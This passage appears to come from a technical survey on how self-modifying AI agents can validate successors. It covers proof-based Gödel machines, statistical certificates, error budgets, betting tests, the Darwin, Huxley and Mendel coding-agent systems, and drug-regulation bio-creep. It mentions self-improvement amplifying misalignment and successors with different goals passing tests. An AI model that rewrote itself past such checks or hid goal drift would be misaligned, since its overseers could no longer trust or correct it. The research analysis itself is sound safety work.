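If the machine leaves its program as it is, it keeps searching for something better. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's earnings from $10 to $12 an hour but delete the proof searcher, while one more hour of searching would find a rewrite worth $15 an hour. If the machine has a long life ahead, the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method. He also gives a relaxed version in which the machine switches once it has proved that switching is no worse.

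The machine can easily prove some target theorems, such as one for a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead, but it must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove. Even without the Löbian obstacle, it could prove little about the changes that matter to a present-day agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a tool for running tests, which may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another. The outcome depends on how a language model responds to the tool, and nobody has axioms that describe those responses.

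The methods that follow use data instead of proof. Most also set a lower standard, because they compare the successor with the present agent rather than with what further searching might find.

### Judging a successor from old records

Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its return is the total reward from one run. The method accepts a new policy only if a confidence bound on its performance meets a stated requirement. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite it for this reason as a forerunner of their own method in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. The bound can be calculated from runs of the old policy, so the predecessor can test a successor without letting it act.

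It does this by reweighting the old runs. Suppose that the old policy writes a pair to the registers with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves them alone, while the new policy would write with probability 0.5. Writing is five times as common under the new policy, so each recorded run in which the old policy wrote gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each other run gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 5/9. The expected value of the weighted return is then

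0.1 × 5 × (average return when writing) + 0.9 × 5/9 × (average return otherwise),

which gives each case its correct share of one half. If a run contains several decisions, its weight is the product of their ratios.

The method subtracts an allowance for chance from the weighted average to get a lower bound, which has at most a chosen probability, such as 5%, of exceeding the true average. It uses one part of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to test it, since a candidate chosen for its results on certain runs will look too good on those runs. If the bound falls short of the requirement, which could be the old policy's average return, the method returns no policy and the predecessor keeps its old one.

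This outcome is likely when the two policies differ a lot. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the predecessor has 1,000 recorded runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 0.039 times the largest possible weight. If each run involves one decision and the largest weight is 5, the allowance is 0.19. With two such decisions, the largest weight is 25 and the allowance is 0.97, so almost no candidate could pass. Sharper inequalities reduce the allowance, but the largest weight still grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If the new policy would take an action that the old one never took, the records contain no evidence about that action.

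The method therefore favours small changes, and a candidate that fails the test may still be an improvement. A coding agent that rewrites its own tools takes actions that are not in the old records, so designers of such agents run each candidate anew.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' system improves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The language model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites the code around it, including its tools and its way of working. The system starts with one agent that can only run shell commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds it takes these steps:

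1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the child on coding tasks.
4. It adds the child to the archive if the child runs and can still edit code.

A child can enter the archive without outscoring its parent. The best agent's ancestry includes two dips in score, and a version of the system that kept only the latest agent did worse. Keeping a weak agent in an archive does little harm because the other agents remain available, but a predecessor that hands over control to a weak successor may be unable to take it back.

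Agents that score higher are tested on more tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes and other changes to real Python projects, every agent gets 10 tasks, and those that can edit code get 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140. The 40% threshold is a rule of thumb based on the noise in preliminary runs and has no stated chance of error. With 60 tasks, the standard error of a 40% score is about 6 percentage points.

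The best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 tasks and the first agent solved 20.0%, a gap of more than six standard errors, which is too large to be luck. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% for the first agent to 38.0% for the best on a sample of 50 tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent's score barely changed between the sample and the full set, but the best agent's fell by about 7 points. One would expect this drop when the best of many agents is chosen on a small sample, because the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. A predecessor should therefore not use the score that selected a successor to forecast its performance.

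The improvements also carried over to other settings. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the first agent's score.

### When a good score predicts poor descendants

The Darwin machine relies on the assumption that an agent better at coding is also better at improving itself, since self-modification is a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that this assumption often fails and that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be.

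The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and each of its three children solves 3 of 10. A's clade has solved 15 of 40. Agent B solves 4 of 10, but its three children solve 7 each, so B's clade has solved 25 of 40. To choose the next parent, the machine draws a plausible success rate for each clade from a probability distribution that narrows as results come in, and picks the clade with the highest draw. It will usually pick B. Under certain assumptions, an agent that had access to the true value of its clade measure could reproduce the choices of Schmidhuber's proof-based machine.

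This helps a search that can return to any agent in its tree. It helps much less with a single handover, because the successor has no descendants yet and the predecessor has only the successor's own score to judge it by.

Later systems score higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues reran the Huxley-Gödel Machine with a newer language model and compared it with their own system. Their system lets an agent learn from comparisons between its attempts at two tasks, or between its attempt and another agent's at the same task.

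| System | Benchmark | Tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench Verified | 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | Polyglot | 225 | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley (rerun) | SWE-bench Verified | 60 | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Huxley (rerun) | Polyglot | 60 | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel | SWE-bench Verified | 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel | Polyglot | 60 | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The first agent in the 2026 runs already beats the Darwin machine's best, presumably because its language model is better. Only the gains within each row are much use for judging self-improvement, and some of those are hard to interpret. The Mendel machine's rise from 68.3% to 78.3% means 47 solved tasks instead of 41. If the old and new agents were equally good, then for each task that only one of them solved, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved it. If the new agent solved everything the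 old one did plus six more tasks, the chance of all six going its way would be 1 in 64. If it instead solved nine new tasks and lost three old ones, the chance of a result at least that favourable would be about 7%. The search also chose the winner from 24 new agents, which makes a lucky result more likely.

A gain on one benchmark may also transfer poorly to others. In Liu and colleagues' rerun, the Huxley agent evolved on Polyglot gained 27 points on that benchmark. On two benchmarks it had not evolved on, it gained 1.6 points on one and lost 3.4 on the other. The Mendel agent gained 13.3 and 10.0 points on the same two. One safeguard is to test each rewrite on tasks withheld from the search. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* notes that the AIDE² system keeps a self-rewrite only after a hidden evaluation of this kind.

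### Limiting what the agent can become

A hidden test set loses its value if the agent keeps trying changes until one happens to do well on it. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows when an agent can keep modifying itself and still generalise from its data.

They model the agent as a learner that chooses a predictor from a class, such as a rule for telling winning pairs from losing ones. The agent can replace the class by modifying itself. They measure the class's capacity by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because they can give any single point either label, but none of them can label a smaller number yes and a larger one no. Rules that output yes where a polynomial of degree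 d is positive have VC dimension d + 1.

Wang and colleagues call a class learnable if, for any margin and any confidence level below 100%, there is a number of examples that is enough, whatever distribution they come from, to bring the learner's error within that margin of the best error in the class, at that confidence. They consider the union of all the classes that the agent's way of modifying itself could lead to, and prove that this union is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

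If the VC dimension is at most K, then with m examples the measured error of every predictor in the union is close to its true error. The largest gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / m).

If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any m there are 2m points that the agent's predictors can label in every possible way. Suppose coin flips determine the true labels. Some reachable predictor labels all the points correctly, but after m examples the learner has seen the labels of at most half the points and can only guess the others, so its average error is at least 25%.

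An agent can get into this situation through changes that each look sensible. Suppose it raises the degree of its polynomial by one whenever this improves the fit to its data. With m data points, a polynomial of degree m − 1 can fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, so the final rule may fail to predict new data even though each step improved the fit.

The theorem concerns the union of the classes because capping each class separately is not enough. A class with a single predictor has VC dimension 0, but a long series of such classes could include every possible predictor. The first version of the paper, titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, capped each class separately, and the revised version corrects this.

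### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule with two gates. Before looking at the validation data, the agent fixes a collection of predictors with VC dimension at most K. It also chooses ε so that, with probability 1 − δ, the validation error of every predictor in the collection is within ε of its true error. It then accepts a change only if

- the new predictor's validation error is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest improvement worth having, and
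- the new class lies inside the fixed collection.

If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, a change must lower the validation error by 5 points, for example from 30% to 25%. The old predictor's true error is then at least 28% and the new one's at most 27%, so the true error has fallen by at least τ.

Because ε covers the whole collection, the agent can use the same validation data for any number of changes without adding to the total risk δ. The agent can also accept only a limited number of changes. If the true error starts at 30% and the best predictor in the collection has an error of 5%, the agent can accept at most 25 improvements of one percentage point each.

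However, the rule needs a lot of data. If the agent can rewrite 10,000 bits of its code, about 1,250 characters, there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ possible programs, so the VC dimension is at most 10,000. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once, with an ε of 5 points and a δ of 5%, shows that about 1.4 million validation tasks are enough. Estimating one agent's error to the same accuracy takes only 738 tasks, but then each new candidate needs fresh tasks and adds another chance of error. The 60-task tests of the coding agents are far too small for either approach.

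Wang and colleagues accept that large neural networks often generalise much better than such worst-case bounds predict. A self-modifying agent with unbounded capacity may therefore do well on the tasks it actually faces. The theorem shows only that no guarantee can cover every distribution. The rule also assumes that training and validation examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that the agent cannot weaken the gates.

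### Gains on failures, losses elsewhere

Coding agents usually modify themselves in response to tasks they failed. A change that fixes those failures may also break something that worked. In their theory, Cai and colleagues weigh these two effects for changes to an agent's harness, which is the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model.

Let Z be the current agent's failure rate, and score each task from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues split the change in the average score into two parts:

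- L is the contribution from tasks the current agent fails. It equals Z times the average change in score on those tasks.
- D is the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks the current agent gets right.

(An agent's output can vary from run to run, so a task that it fails 30% of the time counts 30% towards the first group and 70% towards the second.) If every change on the second group were a loss, that group would lower the average score by (1 − Z) × D. Hence

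change in average score ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

Suppose the agent fails 40% of its tasks and a new harness raises its score on those tasks by 0.2 on average. Then L is 0.08. If D is 0.1, the possible loss on the other 60% is 0.06, so the new harness improves the overall average by at least 0.02. If D is 0.15, the possible loss is 0.09 and the bound no longer guarantees an improvement.

The predecessor has only estimates of these numbers. Its rule is to accept a change if the estimated L is at least τ, the estimated D is at most δ, and

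τ − e(L) − (1 − Z + e(Z)) × (δ + e(D)) > 0,

where Z is now the estimated failure rate and each e is the error bound for one estimate. The probability of accepting a change whose true gain is below the left-hand side is then at most a figure fixed by the sampling. (Cai and colleagues also call their rule "Two-Gate", though neither gate concerns capacity.) With τ = 0.08, δ = 0.1 and error bounds of 0.01, the left-hand side is about 0.003, just enough to accept. With error bounds of 0.02 it is negative.

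A predecessor that cares only about the average score could estimate the change in that score directly, with one estimate instead of three. The more complicated rule also limits how much the successor's behaviour changes on tasks that already go well, but it creates a performance ceiling. With δ = 0.1 and tasks that either succeed or fail, an agent that succeeds more than about 91% of the time can never pass, even with perfect estimates, because its remaining failures are too few to make up for the losses the rule assumes.

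Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that removes this ceiling by measuring the candidate's actual losses on the second group. Even so, they prove that as an agent improves, the number of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least in inverse proportion to the agent's remaining distance from a perfect score.

They also tried validation on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems. Three methods of generating changes produced 288 outputs, each validated on 48 tasks. The target was an L of at least 0.05 and a D of at most 0.5. Only two outputs passed, though on separate tasks between 26% and 39% of the outputs from each method appeared to meet the target. One rejected change had an estimated L of 0.146, but its lower confidence bound was 0.038, just under the target. Further runs confirmed that it raised the average score on the separate tasks by at least 0.056. With so few tasks,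 a careful rule rejects real improvements, while the coding agents' searches risk keeping changes that scored well only by luck.

The target in this trial was also so loose that, with L at 0.05 and D at 0.5, the theory's bound guarantees a gain only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks. Measuring the average directly confirmed that the rejected change was an improvement.

### Averages, goals and later successors

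These statistical guarantees concern an average over a stated distribution of tasks. Suppose in the register task the predecessor earns $20 half the time and otherwise leaves the registers alone, for an average of $10. A successor earns $20 on 99% of tasks and loses $1,000 on 0.1%, for an average of $18.80. It passes any accurate test of the average. A predecessor that cares only about average earnings should hand over to it, but one that must never lose $1,000 should not. Testing could easily miss the danger, since a test with 200 tasks has an 82% chance of showing no such loss.

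The average can change if the tasks change. Cai and colleagues subtract an allowance for shifts in the task distribution from the guaranteed gain, but the predecessor must be able to bound the shift before it hands over. Users may start to bring different tasks because the agent has changed.

A good score is also weak evidence about the successor's goals, because a program with different goals can do equally well on the tested tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

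The successor will also choose successors of its own. The target theorem in Schmidhuber's machine accounts for those choices, because the utility of a rewrite includes the effects of every later rewrite it leads to. A test of present performance leaves them out. For example, Cai and colleagues construct a case in which an agent's first change passes validation and raises its average score, but the improved agent can never again produce a change that meets the target.

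## How does risk accumulate over a long line of successors?

A successor that passes every test will later choose its own successor, and the line may run to thousands of handovers. If each handover independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that 100 handovers all go well is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 69 handovers, at least one failure is more likely than not, and after 1,000, the chance of no failures is about 1 in 23,000.

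In the register task, a risk of 1% is below the break-even risk of about 2%, so each of these handovers looks worthwhile on its own. The break-even risk is lower if a bad successor also ends the line. If 99 later rounds would each earn $20, a bad handover in the first round loses that $1,980 in addition to the $1,000, and the break-even risk falls to 20/3,000, or about 0.7%. The predecessor should therefore accept less risk now if it expects later successors to earn more.

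### Independent and shared failures

The 37% figure assumes that failures are independent. If one hidden flaw would ruin all 100 handovers, and it has a 1% chance of existing, the total risk is only 1%. If at most one handover can fail in any run, the separate risks add up to 100%. However the failures are related, the total risk can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, a limit statisticians call the union bound.

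Yudkowsky used the difference between independent and shared failures to argue for proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 LessWrong post announcing the paper on the Löbian obstacle. If a set of axioms is true, even a billion proofs from it will all have true conclusions, so the proofs share a single risk that an axiom is false. Each test on a fresh sample adds a new chance of error. Yudkowsky therefore considered statistical testing unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as edits to the code that represents an agent's goals. He wanted to avoid adding a significant risk with each change, not to reach absolute safety.

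### How much does extreme confidence cost?

A commenter on the post objected that some statistical methods amount to proofs, because they can show that the probability of failure is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky asked how any method could show this for a general problem without trying 10¹⁰⁰ examples. The commenter answered that the number of examples needed depends on the claim, and that far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ samples can show, with the same confidence, that two averages differ by at most 0.01.

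Comparing how many test runs each claim requires settles most of this dispute. The first row below uses Hoeffding's inequality for scores between 0 and 1, and the other rows give the number of runs needed without a failure.

| Claim | Runs for an error rate of 1% | Runs for an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| The true average is within 0.01 of the measured one | 26,500 | 1.15 million |
| The program has no fault that each run would expose half the time | 7 | 333 |
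| The failure rate is below one in a million | 4.6 million | 230 million |
| The failure rate is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4.6 × 10¹⁰⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰² |

In every row, greater confidence multiplies the number of runs by at most 50, because that number grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls. A lower failure rate requires many more runs, because the number grows in direct proportion to the inverse of the failure rate. So the commenter was right about averages. Yudkowsky had already allowed for faults like the one in the second row. Some tests for prime numbers rely on such faults, since each random trial exposes a composite number at least half the time. But the post was about rare catastrophic failures, and the objection to direct testing still holds for those.

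Yudkowsky offered to accept a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per change from any statistical technique "whose assumptions are true". Meeting the condition about assumptions is harder than reaching the probability. Every figure in the table assumes representative test cases, and a one-in-a-million chance that this assumption is false outweighs any result near 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Proof has a similar limit in practice because, as another commenter pointed out, a theorem prover on ordinary hardware goes wrong far more often than once in 10¹⁰⁰ runs.

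Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter noted that the risk at each step need not be tiny if it falls fast enough. Risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to about 1.1%, however long the line. Someone asked why independent risks would fall like this. The commenter expected an AI's goals to become more stable over time, as growth had in the Chinese economy, but that is a weak reason to rely on the risk falling. For errors in testing, however, the agent can make the risk fall by requiring stronger evidence at each successive step.

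### Error budgets

An error budget is a total probability, d, of ever making a false acceptance, meaning the adoption of a successor that does not improve on its predecessor by the stated measure. The agent divides d among all the tests it will run. If it knows that there will be K tests, it can run each at level d/K, so that a bad candidate passes with a probability of at most d/K. If it doesn't know how many there will be, it can run test number k at level

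d / (k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel when we add the levels. The first N levels sum to d × (1 − 1/(N + 1)), which stays below d for every N. With d at 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth about 0.0005%. Levels of d/k would fall too slowly, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit.

Because of the same logarithm, the data a test needs grows slowly as the levels shrink. The millionth test needs only about eight times as much data as the first to detect an improvement of the same size.

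The agent must count every test it starts, including those that candidates fail. Otherwise it could retest a bad candidate until the candidate passed. It must also set each test's level before seeing the data, and it can't extend a fixed-length test because the result was disappointing.

### Tests that work like bets

An ordinary test assumes a fixed number of runs. If a predecessor checks a 5% test after every run and stops as soon as it passes, even a candidate that is exactly as good as the old program will eventually pass. A betting test, also called an anytime-valid test, lets the predecessor check the result at any time.

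The predecessor starts with an imaginary $1. It runs the candidate and the old program on the same task and computes X, the candidate's score minus the old program's, on a scale from −1 to 1. It always bets 20% of its balance on the candidate, so each comparison multiplies the balance by

1 + 0.2 × X.

If every comparison is a plain win or loss, the balance after w wins and l losses is 1.2ʷ × 0.8ˡ. The predecessor accepts the candidate when the balance reaches 1 divided by the test's level. At a level of 2.5%, the balance must reach $40, which takes 21 straight wins. For the tenth test in the example above, the balance must reach $2,200, which takes 43.

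The error rate follows from Ville's inequality. If the candidate is no better than the old program, no bet is favourable, so the average balance never exceeds $1. Suppose the predecessor stops betting when its balance reaches $40, which happens with probability q. Those cases alone contribute 40 × q dollars to the average, so q is at most 1/40. The argument works for any stopping balance and any number of comparisons.

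A commenter in the 2013 thread had proposed applying similar mathematics, the theory of martingales, to the whole problem. A martingale models a fair game, in which the expected balance after the next round equals the present balance. The commenter hoped to design agents for which any step towards failure is balanced by the chance of a step away. Someone replied with the example of a civilisation that controls 90% of the universe's resources and can never recover once it has none. If its expected share never falls, it has at least a 90% chance of surviving forever. The person who replied objected that this restates the goal without showing how to reach it, and Yudkowsky could not see where the underlying guarantee would come from if the agent's circumstances kept changing.

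Betting tests apply this mathematics to the narrower question of whether a candidate is better than the program it would replace. The comparisons don't have to be independent, as long as the next comparison has an expected X of zero or less when the candidate is no better, whatever has happened so far. The tests cannot cover circumstances in which nobody has compared the two programs.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

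Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, combined these tests with an error budget. Their Statistical Gödel Machine keeps the outer loop of Schmidhuber's design but replaces the proof of improvement with a statistical certificate, which is evidence that meets a fixed rule and so authorises the adoption of one particular successor. They revised the paper heavily in September 2026. For each proposed change, the machine in the revised version takes these steps:

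1. A proposer suggests a candidate. It may use any method and may learn from all earlier results.
2. The machine runs a short, cheap screening test and drops the candidate if it looks unpromising.
3. Otherwise, the machine freezes the candidate and the current program and opens confirmation number k, with a level of d/(k(k + 1)).
4. It compares the two programs on fresh data and adopts the candidate only if the candidate passes.

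Screening uses none of the budget, because passing it is not enough for a candidate to be adopted. The October 2025 version presented this exemption as one of its main contributions. In a demonstration, Wu and colleagues added 4 percentage points to each candidate's measured accuracy at the confirmation stage. The rule that counted only confirmations against the budget accepted the artificial gain, and a rule that counted every round did not. But the second rule never sent the first round's candidate to confirmation, so the comparison was uneven. The revision lists the exemption as an option with no general advantage.

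The main theorem states that the probability of any false acceptance, over the machine's whole life, is at most d. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix everything that happened before confirmation k, including which candidate the proposer chose. If this candidate is no improvement, it passes with a probability of at most the level of confirmation k. If it is an improvement, accepting it is not a false acceptance.
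2. This holds for every possible history, so it also holds on average. The probability of a false acceptance at confirmation k is at most its level.
3. By the union bound, the probability of any false acceptance is at most the sum of the levels, which is at most d.

The proof does not require the confirmations to be independent, so the proposer can design each candidate in response to earlier failures. If the measure of success stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − d the true score rises at every adoption.

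The October 2025 version also had a theorem about betting tests, but its procedure carried the balance over from one candidate to the next. A good candidate could then build up a balance large enough to admit a bad one after it. The revised procedure avoids this by starting each confirmation with a new $1.

The bound d limits the chance that the machine ever accepts a bad candidate, not the probability that a candidate it has accepted is bad. If every candidate during the machine's lifetime is bad, it has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting one, but any candidate it does accept is certainly bad. The bound also covers only the stated measure. Suppose each adopted change raises the average score but has an independent 1% chance of introducing a dangerous flaw that the score doesn't reflect. After 100 adoptions, the chance of at least one such flaw is again 63%, even if the machine never makes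 a false acceptance.

### Gains that lost their certificates

The October 2025 version reported certified gains on several standard benchmarks, but the revision no longer counts some of them. One was on CIFAR-10, a set of small images to be sorted into ten classes. Training with a smaller batch size raised accuracy from about 85.5% to 87.9% over 25 pairs of training runs. The lower bound on the true gain was just above zero in the first version and is about −80 percentage points in the revision.

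The 2.35-point gain is hardly in doubt. The spread between runs was under one point, which makes the gain about 16 times the standard error. But the tests are designed to hold for any distribution of results, and the difference in accuracy between two runs could in principle be anything from −100 to 100 points. The tests therefore have to allow for rare, disastrous training runs that 25 pairs might easily miss. By Hoeffding's inequality, that allowance is about 43 points at 90% confidence, far more than the gain. The same calculation would reject the first version's best-known result, a gain of 5.5 points on the harder CIFAR-100 from 30 pairs.

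A second gain came in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task with highly variable results. The average return rose by 513 over 19 pairs of runs, from −480 to 34. The plotted lower bounds for the raw returns stay below zero, and Wu and colleagues now write that the graph does not show certification. They keep a separate 40-round learning run as exploratory evidence only.

The revision reports a new run on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, which gets more evidence from each model by comparing the old and new models image by image. For each confirmation, the machine draws images at random from a fixed pool and counts those that only one model classifies correctly. If the new model is no better on the pool, it is correct on at most half of these images on average. If there are 100 such images, the new model must be right on at least 61 to pass at the 2.5% level, and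 on at least 63 at the 0.83% level.

This run did replace the working model, but Wu and colleagues limited it in advance to two confirmations, so it provides little evidence about a long line of successors. Each confirmation draws new images at random from the pool, so the test remains valid even if the proposer knows the earlier results. But the guarantee covers only that pool, and a proposer could learn its peculiarities. The test also certifies one trained model, whereas the CIFAR-10 comparison concerned a training method, which might produce a worse model the next time it is used.

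### What a budget buys

To study longer lines of successors, Wu and colleagues used simulations in which they knew the true effect of every change. In one, the program estimates the areas under 36 curves, and each candidate changes the number of intervals the program uses. The score is the share of estimates that fall within a set tolerance of the exact answer.

When screening alone decided, 76.5% of simulated lines made a false acceptance at a tolerance of 0.001. With confirmation, none of 2,000 lines did, so the true rate is probably below about 0.15%. Confirmation used 8.9 times as much evidence. A rule that confirmed every candidate at a constant 5% level also had no observed errors. The experiment therefore supports using a second test on fresh data but does not show that the shrinking levels are necessary.

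The other simulation compares the constant 5% rule with a total budget of 5%. In each of 40 rounds, the candidate has a 25% chance of a large true gain, a 20% chance of a small one (0.05), a 30% chance of no gain and a 25% chance of being harmful. The table shows results for two sizes of large gain, with 2,000 simulated lines of successors per row.

| Large gain | Rule | Lines with a false acceptance | Improvements accepted per line | Final utility |
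|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.303 |
| 0.25 | 5% in total | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.254 |
| 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | 5% in total | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 |

The budget cut false acceptances by more than 90%. It reduced final utility by about 4% when the large gains were 0.25, and by about three-quarters when they were 0.10. It prevented very little harm, because nearly all the false acceptances under the constant rule were of candidates with no effect, and only one line in 2,000 adopted a harmful change.

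A predecessor that cares only about the measured score would do better here with the constant rule. The case for a budget is stronger in a longer line, because the constant rule's errors keep accumulating while the budget limits the total probability of error to 5%. It is also stronger if the score leaves something out, because a replacement with the same score could have different goals.

### Why small improvements stop passing

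The shared budget hinders improvement so much when gains are small because the simulation allows at most 512 comparisons per confirmation. Wu and colleagues calculated how often a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons, a true gain of 0.10, would pass. At a constant level of 5%, it passes 28.7% of the time. Under the shared budget, it passes 23.6% of the time at the first confirmation, 15.1% at the second, 4.6% at the tenth and 1.0% at the fortieth. The candidate must also pass screening, which it does only 39% of the time.

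Part of the problem is that a bet of 20% is too large for so small an advantage. At a win rate of 55%, the losses slightly outweigh the gains in the long run, so the balance tends to shrink even though the candidate is better. A bet of 10% would make the balance grow by about 0.5% per comparison. It would typically take around 740 comparisons to reach the $40 needed for the first confirmation and around 1,540 to reach the $2,200 needed for the tenth, so even with this bet the test would usually run out of comparisons.

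Wu and colleagues also split the stake among six bets of different sizes, but this did worse, and only 1.7% of candidates passed at the tenth confirmation. They calculated that no test with 512 comparisons could pass more than 14.6% of these candidates at that level. The machine would need more data for later confirmations and would have to plan for this in advance.

### A finite number of acceptances

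If the machine never uses more data per confirmation, it will eventually stop accepting changes. For example, if each confirmation consists of ten comparisons, each a win or a loss, a candidate exactly as good as the old program wins all ten with probability 1/1,024. With a total budget of 5%, the sixth confirmation has a level of 1/840, so ten straight wins are enough to pass. The seventh has a level of 1/1,120, so even ten wins are not enough unless the rule also involves a random draw.

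Wu and colleagues prove a more general result under these conditions:

- The levels of all the confirmations add up to at most d.
- For each confirmation, there is a reference model of a candidate that is no improvement, and under this model the test accepts with a probability of at most its level.
- There is a constant C, the same for every confirmation, such that no result is more than C times as likely in reality as under the reference model.

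Each confirmation then accepts its candidate, good or bad, with probability at most C times the confirmation's level. Summing these bounds shows that the expected number of acceptances over an infinite life is at most C × d, so the number of acceptances is finite with probability 1.

With N win-or-loss comparisons per confirmation, C is 2ᴺ, because the reference model gives every sequence of results a probability of 1/2ᴺ and no actual probability exceeds 1. For 512 comparisons, C × d is more than 10¹⁵², so the theorem gives no useful estimate of when the acceptances stop. Small improvements will rarely pass long before the acceptances stop.

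The finite-acceptance result resembles the countdown of proof-based agents, in which an agent that starts with theory T₇ can approve only seven successors in turn. Both agents start with a limited stock that they use up as they approve successors, so neither can continue forever. The likeness is only structural, because the countdown follows from Löb's theorem, while the finite-acceptance result uses only sums of probabilities and would hold equally for a company that tests new drugs.

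The two limits also differ in how they are used up and whether they can be escaped. A proof-based agent uses up a level only when it approves a successor. Failed confirmations also count toward the statistical machine's limit, but its successors do not become weaker reasoners. More computing time cannot restore a proof-based agent's lost level, but the statistical machine can escape its limit by collecting more data for each new confirmation, since C then has no fixed value. This works only while the remaining improvements are large enough to detect. If the score has a maximum, a line that really improves at every step must eventually make smaller and smaller gains, which take ever more data to detect.

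Statisticians use the term alpha-death for when a testing procedure's remaining budget is too small to accept anything. One remedy is alpha-investing, which adds to the budget each time the procedure accepts a candidate. In its usual form, it limits the expected share of acceptances that are false, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of any false acceptance. With a 5% limit, up to five of 100 acceptances would be false on average. This may suit a company that can withdraw a bad product, but a predecessor may be unable to reverse even one bad handover. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) keeps a fixed budget and builds a larger agent around tests of this kind.

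### Decline through small permitted losses

A line of successors can also get worse without any single bad handover. Drug regulators call this bio-creep. They can approve a new drug if it is shown to be "non-inferior" to an existing one, meaning worse by no more than a set margin. If each new drug is compared only with the last one, the permitted losses can add up.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same effect in software. The US Food and Drug Administration had traditionally approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers deploy updates without further review if they followed a procedure agreed in advance, but did not specify what the procedure should require. Feng and colleagues assumed that a manufacturer might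 propose any update, including a harmful one, because companies sometimes change a product just to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with it. A predecessor that does not trust the source of its candidate successors is in much the same position as the regulator.

They call an update acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens no other by more than the margin. For software that detects a disease, the usual measures are sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). One product in their paper, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. With a margin of 2 percentage points, ten updates could each raise specificity slightly and lower sensitivity by 2 points. Each update would be acceptable, but together they would reduce sensitivity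 to 67%.

Feng and colleagues examined two simple policies that a regulator might adopt. Both test each update at a fixed level such as 5%:

- "Reset" compares the update with the currently approved version. It encourages improvement but permits the steady decline in this example.
- "Baseline" compares the update with the version that the regulator first approved. This limits the permitted decline to a single margin, but a much improved version can give way to one that is barely as good as the original.

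Errors in testing add to the decline under either policy. If a manufacturer submits 100 unacceptable updates and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies with no guarantee on their error rates.

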